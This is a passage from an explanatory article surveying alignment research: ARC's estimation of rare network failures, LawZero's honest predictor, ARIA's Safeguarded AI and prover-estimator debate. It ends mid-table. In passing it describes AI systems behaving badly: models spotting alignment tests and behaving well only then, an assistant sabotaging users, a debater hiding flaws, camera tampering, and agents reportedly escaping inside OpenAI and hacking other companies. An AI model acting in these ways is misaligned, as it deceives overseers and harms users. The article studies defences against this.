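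The break in the loss data has not appeared in two capability indices. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The indices do show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speedup of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, some of what looks like continuing acceleration may be the same improvement reaching different companies at different times.

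None of this is evidence of a sudden loss of alignment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, when models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. The curve therefore describes models before most of their alignment training. It also shows faster improvement rather than a discrete jump, although particular abilities might still appear abruptly as loss falls. The data matters most for the claim that people will fail to intervene, because if each generation of models arrives sooner, researchers have less time to find out what went wrong with the last one.

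### Whether anyone studies the whole argument

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to give a system a goal, confirm that it has the goal, let its abilities rise sharply, and then check the goal again. No published experiment appears to do this. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues came fairly close in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that the misalignment Betley's team discovered can appear abruptly during training. But their models were being trained on bad advice, and the models' general abilities weren't rising.

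Soares wrote in 2022 that almost nobody was working on this problem, and in a follow-up he went through a range of research proposals to explain why he thought so. His claim is still mostly true. Byrnes has thought about the whole argument in detail, and his work on motives is partly a response to it, but he has no experiment. According to Arb Research, most alignment work at companies assumes that progress will be "generally smooth" and that the relevant abilities are harder to achieve than alignment.

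Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI development does link capabilities to alignment. As Kaplan describes it, companies would set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This would give alignment researchers time to catch up. But someone would have to decide what is good enough for the next, more capable model, and Soares thinks success with weaker models is little help in judging that.

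A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible, since researchers can already produce grokking on demand. They could train a network to prefer one kind of outcome, let it suddenly learn a general skill, and test whether the preference survives. Byrnes could fairly object that such a network still can't learn open-endedly, so the result would be weak evidence about a real sharp left turn, but researchers would at least have a measurement in place of part of the evolution analogy.

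Alignment is becoming harder to measure reliably in frontier models. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised an alignment test could pass both before and after a jump in ability, even if its goals had changed.

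## Who tries to prove things about trained neural networks?

If a model can recognise alignment tests, running more of them may not reveal how it would behave elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Prove" is a slightly strong word for this, because ARC wants mechanistic estimates. These are calculations from a network's internal structure that have a small expected error but can still be wrong about a particular network.

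The earlier agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the bank with the tampered camera. By its own account, ARC rejected any method if its researchers could think of a plausible story in which it eventually broke down. This let them discard many ideas on paper but gave them little to measure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman described the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling would reveal. The two agendas are connected because a good explanation of why the bank's model predicts footage so well would include whether a given prediction depends on the money or only on the camera.

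### Why sampling is not enough

Suppose a coding assistant sabotages its user's work on one input in a million, and its developers check 10,000 random inputs. The chance that they see no sabotage, and so estimate a rate of zero, is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. If they catch one case, their estimate will be a hundred times too high. The standard error of the estimate is √(10⁻⁶/10,000) = 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the true rate.

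By the usual measure, mean squared error, always answering "zero" without looking at the model beats the sampling estimate. Its error is (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for sampling. Sampling catches up at a million inputs and is a hundred times better at 100 million. A method that always answers zero therefore can't match sampling at every budget, but it may do so at the budgets available to developers. So for rare failures, ARC has to beat sampling by a wide margin.

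It hopes to do this by breaking a failure into parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so developers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. But they could measure the probability of each condition separately to within about 10% with 100 million samples, then multiply the results. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* explains that such tiny probabilities matter because even a one-in-a-million failure would happen often with billions of people using a model for years.

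The multiplication is only valid if the conditions are independent. Suppose the three conditions are that the assistant concludes nobody is watching, has access to a password and has a use for it, and that each has a probability of one in a million. If the assistant goes looking for passwords whenever it thinks nobody is watching, the conditions aren't independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Sampling can't show whether the conditions are independent, because it would have to find the rare combinations. The argument for independence has to come from understanding how the network works.

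### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs on m random inputs estimates its average output with a mean squared error of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the output across inputs. Roughly, the conjecture is that some estimator can do at least as well with the same amount of computation, whatever m is, if it also receives enough advice about the network's structure.

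The advice has to be limited in length, because otherwise it could contain the answers. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, hopes that a network with a trillion parameters needs advice of about the same size, and that the same advice would help with all typical questions about it. A very specific question might need a little more. The advice would be in a mathematical language, and no human would have to understand it. A network with random weights should need no advice, since it has no structure to describe.

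This rests on a broader belief that if a surprising pattern holds in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC adds that the reason, written in a suitable language, is not much longer than the statement of the pattern. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes near a large number N have a density of about 1/ln N. If we treat two numbers that differ by 2 as being prime independently, apart from simple corrections for divisibility, we can estimate the number of "twin" prime pairs. This predicts about 8,250 pairs below a million, and the actual count is 8,169. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

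ARC's researchers tested the principle informally by going through famous theorems and conjectures. According to David Matolcsi, who took part, they found a simple explanation in nearly every case. The most awkward exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers found no simple argument for it. Famous results are also a favourable sample, because people tend to study and remember patterns they can explain. And without a formal language for these arguments, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is really short.

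Even if explanations always exist, ARC has to find them. Christiano thinks they very likely do exist, but that finding one is probably much harder than finding the pattern in the first place. He still hopes that if gradient descent, the standard training method, can find a network that plays chess, a similar method can find an explanation of how it plays.

### Results on random networks

ARC's clearest results so far are about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random, then estimated the resulting network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

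For a single neuron, a calculation can replace sampling. Suppose the neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. The sum is close to normally distributed, especially in wide networks, so nearly the same formula works again. To correct for the difference, Wu and colleagues track cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second covers how neurons vary individually and together, and the third measures skew. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. The algorithm computes these numbers layer by layer and can include more of them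 for greater accuracy.

For a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n² and the depth is fixed. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions (the rule a neuron applies to its input), but their experiments used the kind of neuron in the example above. On networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, they beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

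Their advantage over sampling grew as the events got rarer, which is what ARC needs. The estimates are also differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect them. In principle, developers could use this to make a network less likely to fail in a particular way, even if the failure never occurs in a sample. So far, Wu and colleagues have used it only to train one small network to imitate another with random weights.

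The proof covers the algorithm's average error over random weights, so even here it guarantees nothing about an individual network. The error may also grow with depth. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this limit by 512.

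The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several problems whose answer is the average of a product of random quantities. These results suggest that the approach isn't specific to one kind of network, though the objects studied are again random.

### The white-box contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants wrote programs that receive a random network's weights and estimate the average output of each neuron. According to AIcrowd, contestants could use any method, including sampling, and were ranked on both accuracy and the amount of computation used. The computation budget in each of the two main phases was enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs.

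The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling won. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. One popular trick was to replace random inputs with a set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere. A security engineer who entered the contest and blogs as jamesrahenry described how one team tested the limits of the analytic approach by replacing every approximation in the standard formulas with its true value, which a contestant could not know. The team found that even this ideal version would have come only about fifth.

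For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the networks on which Wu and colleagues had done so well. Analytic methods did much better this time. In *Everything we tried*, a contestant known as 504aldo put their advantage over sampling at about 200 times. 504aldo was ranked about tenth in September with an entry based on ARC's third-order algorithm. The original algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, while 504aldo's version used a quarter of the budget.

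This is real progress on ARC's problem in only a few months, but some of it comes from numbers that contestants fitted to example networks. To make the estimate more accurate, 504aldo approximated part of the fourth cumulant by multiplying the covariances in each layer by a single number, and doesn't know why this works. In the first phase, two teams found that multiplying the analytic answer by about 0.992 cut their error score by a factor of three, and nobody could derive that number either. If nobody knows why a correction works on random networks, there is no reason to trust it on a trained one. ARC seems to agree, since it said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in methods that rely on fine-tuned constants or heavy sampling.

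Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. One contestant understood that the organisers would announce the winners on 15 November, but no results for either phase seem to have appeared yet.

### From random networks to a frontier model

The largest networks in the contest had 16.8 million parameters, and a frontier model may have 60,000 times as many. Size is probably not the main obstacle, because the theory works better on wider networks. The larger difference is that training adds structure to a network. A random network needs no advice, so success with random networks doesn't test the hardest part of the matching sampling principle, which is whether short advice exists for a trained network and whether anyone can find it.

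A language model also runs in a loop, adding one word to the text each time, so an error in the estimate for one word can affect all the later ones. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 words, a calculation has to go through about a million layers in a row. At a width of 10,000, the ratio of depth to width would be 100, and tracking more cumulants would make the conjectured limit worse. The conjecture is about simple random networks, so the comparison is very rough, but it suggests that ARC needs new ideas for long chains of reasoning.

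Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He gives the ambitious version of the plan about a 0% chance of success, though he thinks the work might produce a useful technique along the way. The organisation's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

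He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. If a model completes "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history, so anyone explaining the model has to take the pattern as given. But if some patterns can be taken as given, "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" might be too, which would hide the deception that ARC wants to find.

An explanation can also go too deep. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might use its whole budget working out a theory of gravity and never get to the parts of the model that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards what the model uses.

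He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to fill the shelves. Similarly, we might explain normal-looking footage by saying that the AI is competent and its goal is to keep the footage looking normal. That explanation would be true whether the AI guards the vault or tampers with the camera.

A colleague at ARC conceded that no realistic use of the method can avoid the problem of unexplained facts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, points out that much of the current agenda is newer than Matolcsi's critique. Christiano then replied to Matolcsi's points in 2026. ARC no longer accepts any fact about a pure computation as given. For example, it should be able to calculate how much less often a chess program wins against a particular opponent after losing its queen,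 more accurately than by playing out games. An explanation may take facts about the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks the search no longer needs to decide which details deserve an explanation. The advice covers the structure the model learned, and the estimator handles everything else by using more computation. He agreed with part of the objection about goals, which is that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's method doesn't guarantee that the second one will be aligned.

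His reply makes the plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious, as he acknowledges. Most of the difficulty now lies in explaining trained networks in purely computational settings, such as board games, and ARC has not yet shown that it can do this in general. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. That is a reasonable milestone, and the random-network results don't bear on whether ARC can reach it. Until it does, applying its theorems to a frontier model would take much more than scaling them up.

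### Christiano's return

Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (dated 4 August 2026 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of AI safety forums) that he was back as executive director. He planned to spend the next six months mainly on the research agenda and wrote that ARC would "likely grow rapidly". Jacob Hilton would stay on as vice president of research.

Christiano is less pessimistic than MIRI's leaders. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's work the most promising backup. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He argues that this is a lot for one small group,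 and that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

In late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. It had one other employee, in operations. Christiano has also been advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and safety committee.

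So the staff list did not yet show the rapid growth, but ARC was recruiting. Christiano advertised for a chief of staff and for someone to lead the automation of ARC's research, and he expected to start hiring researchers again within a few months. ARC also takes on mathematically trained newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* says that ARC wants people who might join full time by September 2027, so some of the growth may come after the point when Christiano expects to know whether the approach is failing.

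## Who tries to build systems whose safety can be proved?

ARC tries to work out what an already trained network will do. Other researchers want to choose the system, or how it is trained, so that they can prove it safe. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, hopes to train an AI that only makes predictions. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, set out to check an AI's plans against a mathematical model of the world. Theorists from the UK AI Security Institute design training games that an honest AI should win.

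### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and LawZero's scientific director, thinks the root of the danger is goals that nobody specified. Language models first learn to imitate people, who want things such as their own survival, and are then rewarded for any answer that wins approval. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a "Scientist AI" that learns in neither way.

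It would start from what they call contextualized data. True and false sentences look alike in ordinary training text, so software would first mark every record as either a fact or a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved statements would count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as something somebody said. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, whether or not the claim itself is true.

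The predictor then has to model why people said what they said, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. Suppose a compound has a 10% chance of being toxic before anyone writes about it, and each author is four times as likely to call it toxic when it is as when it isn't. After two independent authors call it toxic, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a probability of 64%. A model that imitated those two authors would call it toxic without expressing any uncertainty.

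This 64% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have, given a starting assumption and all the data. The training objective reaches zero only if the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior regardless of the effects its answers will have, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted AI announces a 10% risk, but a 99% chance if the AI announces 99%, because depositors panic. Either forecast is correct once announced. But the average squared error is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so rewarding the AI for the accuracy of its published forecasts would teach it to announce 99% and cause a bank run.

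To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues keep the dataset fixed during training. They also forbid rewarding the predictor, correcting it or choosing between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of both announcements. Separate code then chooses between them using criteria that people can audit, such as which one is less harmful.

Bengio and colleagues express part of this rule as a symmetry: training should treat the predictor the same way if equally likely futures were swapped. Suppose an AI's forecasts nudge a point left or right along a line. A predictor with mirror symmetry can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it can steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that the symmetry leaves this gap, and that it is hard to tell from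 a system's behaviour whether its training obeyed the rule.

The last component is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 3 in 10,000 with it, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 1.1. The system withholds the answer if this rise reaches a threshold. But small rises could accumulate. A thousand answers that each added 0.01 would together multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. The safety case therefore has to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

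### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem compares predictors that come out of training with randomly initialised ones that happen to have about the same loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share. Then, at every step of training:

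probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous at any level of loss, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines because it just averages over the levels of loss. The bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either. If training made dangerous predictors a trillion times as common, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

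The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be harmed by 100 risky replies each, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk of 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the number is only an illustration, but the number makes the argument look stronger than it is. A single flaw, such as treating a calm tone as a sign of safety, could cause all 10,000 errors, and if 1% of predictors had that flaw, R would be about 1%. ARC has the same problem when it multiplies small probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

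They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. A pessimist would answer that training might produce a network with goals of its own because such a network predicts well. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to either reveal its plans in its explanations or make coordinated errors, which raise its loss. They also require training to give questions about harm enough weight that these errors raise the loss substantially. That helps, but training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and a network could be accurate on those and wrong on others that come up later.

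Researchers could test the theory by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute it by showing that R is large, though finding none would not show that R is small. For readers who doubt the claim about C, a simpler result is that the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation, so it eventually becomes as safe as the ideal guardrail. That result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that real training would produce before then.

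Safety here is defined relative to the AI's posterior, not to the truth. An honest AI trained on everything known in 1957 would have given a low probability to the idea that thalidomide, then sold as a safe sedative, causes birth defects. Its guardrail would have let a recommendation of the drug through, and that recommendation would have counted as safe under the theorem.

Nobody can build the system from the paper, either. It lists requirements for the software that separates facts from communication acts but gives no algorithm for it. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so somebody would have to relabel an enormous dataset and train a model on it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on relabeled data as an experiment, which seems the obvious next step.

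Their approach to ontology identification resembles Wentworth and Lorell's. They treat "The money is in the vault" as a statement that helps explain the footage, the ledger and the cash count together. They expect the predictor to give the statement its ordinary meaning because a strange one would explain the evidence less well. They concede that this only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may have beliefs that it can't express in words.

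The safety case covers only the predictor, and its largest omission is agents built on top of it. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero describes using the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems and says it is now researching such agents. The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

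David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, designed Safeguarded AI for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. The programme follows an approach that he and his co-authors named "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which results are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in that world model, and the plan goes ahead only if the proof is valid.

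Suppose an AI controls a power grid and the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.2 hertz of 50 hertz. In the world model, each second the controller halves any deviation and disturbances add at most 0.09 hertz. If the deviation is now 0.2 hertz or less, it will be at most 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 hertz a second later, so a grid that starts within the limit never leaves it. This argument covers every possible sequence of disturbances, which no amount of testing could do.

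Proofs about real systems are very hard to find but can still be easy to check. This appealed to people worried about superhuman AI because they could let a system they didn't trust search for both the plan and the proof. They would need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this, but it cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive "by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

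The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA had also planned to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy and clinical trials, as a safer way to offer AI to the public than a general chatbot. But companies were already releasing powerful models, which, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA then dropped the second round of these demonstrations and turned to cybersecurity.

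Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. His successor as director, Nora Ammann, had helped run the programme since before its launch and had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann starts from a different problem: AI agents write software much faster than anyone can check it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

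The programme is therefore building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce proofs. It includes a common mathematical language for systems as different as computer chips and epidemics. The language should also handle cases where nobody can give precise probabilities, which is the kind of uncertainty that Kosoy's convex sets represent. Agents would work in a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Other teams are studying how people can inspect the specifications and how to decide which risks are acceptable when the people affected disagree.

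Cybersecurity comes first because there is evidence that proofs work there. A US military research programme built software with proofs of its key properties, and the software withstood attacks by skilled hackers in systems that included a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the software, though AI might change that. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a firewall, proved correct, for power and water systems that now communicate over the open internet. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build such components in eight-week sprints, after which a separate team will attack each one.

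This is a sensible response to AI-assisted hacking, but it addresses superhuman AI only indirectly. The original programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on that less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead. The new plan wouldn't give an AI better goals or confine one that has bad goals. Secure software would have hindered the AI agents that escaped inside OpenAI and hacked other companies, but it can't stop an AI from persuading an employee to give it access.

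The proof checker is the part most relevant to the pessimists' problem because it lets people accept work from an AI they don't trust, however capable it is, provided they can state exactly what they want. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is also harder for a model in training to fool than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. A gatekeeper would have been useful even against an AI that nobody could steer, but how much frontier models can help depends on whether they stay "reasonably steerable" through 2030, which Ammann lists as an open question.

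### Debates that an honest AI should win

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adopted a more modest standard, the asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training process will produce a system meeting some specification, given enough resources such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The proof doesn't establish how much is enough. The team chose honesty as its first specification, partly because it is easier to define than good values. People could also ask an honest AI whether a plan would cause harm, and let it do alignment research without fearing sabotage.

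Its best-developed example is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI has written a long program and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute step by step until it depends on which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. For example, the debater can claim that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the debater divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of those claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. An opponent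 who guesses has a one in ten chance in each round of picking the range that contains the factor. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the players Alice and Bob:

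1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice wins or loses her bet.
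4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. In the last round the human judge rules on a small claim, which settles the final bet.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of being empty. Suppose Alice bets that 90% is too low for some range. If the truth came out, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so she would average zero. Bob wins because he gave the right probability, even though he doesn't know which range contains the factor.

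According to the theorem, if Alice can break the question into subclaims she can answer correctly, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds of splitting and ρ measures how delicate her argument is. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob also has one that limits her average to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, plus a small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/256, while Bob can limit an Alice who is right 60% of the time to 0.6/256 plus the margin. So if training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly.

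An argument has a low ρ if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a mathematical proof with q essential steps, an error in any one step is enough to invalidate the proof, so ρ is q. Bob can defeat an argument with a high ρ by casting a little doubt on every step, even if the argument is correct. The method therefore rejects some true claims, which makes it less useful, but it is no less safe because it doesn't accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest, which would be a natural use for ARIA's tools.

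The bound on Bob's size grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each round. It contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Alice's reward for honesty also shrinks with depth, to about one millionth for an argument with nine rounds and ρ = 4, so a trainer would need a great many debates to detect it.

A deeper limitation is that the theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Every correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can carry out this procedure, and ordinary training would have to find Bob some other way. The theorem also calls for caution because an earlier preprint defined delicacy wrongly, which made the main result incorrect. Three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found and repaired the error.

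*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might support a full argument that a system is safe. In a summary of that work, UK AISI acknowledges that debate would also need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. With all of these, training would reward the right behaviour. To make sure that the AI behaves that way, developers would have to keep training it while it is in use. Even then, the argument works only in "low-stakes contexts", where further training can correct a mistake. Harms and other pessimists worry about a first mistake that leaves nobody to correct it.

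Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that judges may make systematic errors and that debaters might hide information in their subclaims. They write that the safety case still "has a lot more holes to fill". In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post introducing the protocol, Barnes called the technical work impressive. She also questioned them closely about the need for stable arguments.

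Experiments on this kind of guarantee are still early. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) presents a protocol in which a checker can return the AI it is questioning to an earlier state and ask it something else. In tests with 50 selected images, the checker eventually did less work than it would have needed to compute the answer itself. But the AI did about 60 times as much. On these tasks, the checker could also have estimated the answer by sampling, without the AI's help. The tests also assumed that restoring the AI's state takes no work, which would not be true for a large model.

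None of the six people who wrote the prover-estimator paper now works at UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, co-founded Resolution, originally called Sequent. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras work at Google DeepMind, and the other three are at universities in California and Texas. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, the institute still invites work on formal guarantees for protocols like the one in that paper, and on proofs that some kinds of oversight are impossible.

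### Whether a proof only moves the problem

The usual objection to guaranteed safety is that the world model and the specification are as hard to get right as the AI. If a power station in the earlier example failed and shifted the frequency by 0.3 hertz in one second, the deviation could reach 0.4 hertz. The proof would still be valid for the modeled grid, but it wouldn't apply to the real one. For a superhuman AI, an adequate world model might have to cover human psychology and technologies that nobody has invented yet.

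The specification can fail even if the world model is perfect. A system required only to keep a grid's frequency steady could do so by disconnecting all the customers. A better specification would forbid that, but Goodhart's law applies to it too. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

Defenders can reply that testing has a similar weakness. A company that tests its AI assumes that the future will resemble the tests, usually without writing that assumption down. With a proof, the assumptions are at least explicit, so critics can attack them one at a time. Engineers can also start in areas where good models exist. Cybersecurity is a much easier place to start than the economy, because a program does what its code specifies, apart from hardware faults.

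In case the model is wrong, Ammann proposes continuously checking whether events still fit it. On the grid, a monitor would detect the unexpected jump of 0.3 hertz and hand control to a simpler backup system. This is good engineering for a power grid, but it requires a safe state to fall back on and enough time to reach it. There might be neither if a superhuman AI were pursuing the wrong goal.

LawZero would have the AI learn its world model from data, so nobody has to write it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the definition of harm can be rough, because the predictor does not search for ways around it and can allow for several readings of an ambiguous phrase. This is a good argument if the predictor works alone, but LawZero also wants to use it to screen the actions of other AI systems. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one is approved is in effect searching for mistakes in the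 screening, which brings back the problem of strong optimization against an imperfect definition.

Debate doesn't need a world model or a written specification, because the judge's opinion replaces both. This makes the judge the weak point. If all the judges share a mistaken belief, the answer they would endorse counts as correct under the theorem, and training will teach the AI to give it.

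## How many people and how much money does this add up to?

Most of the agendas described so far have fewer than ten people working on them. Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) for most agendas in its 2025 review. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each spend half the week on corrigibility count as one. The table adds up the entries closest to the pessimists' four problems.

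| Entry in the review | Closest problem | Estimated FTE |
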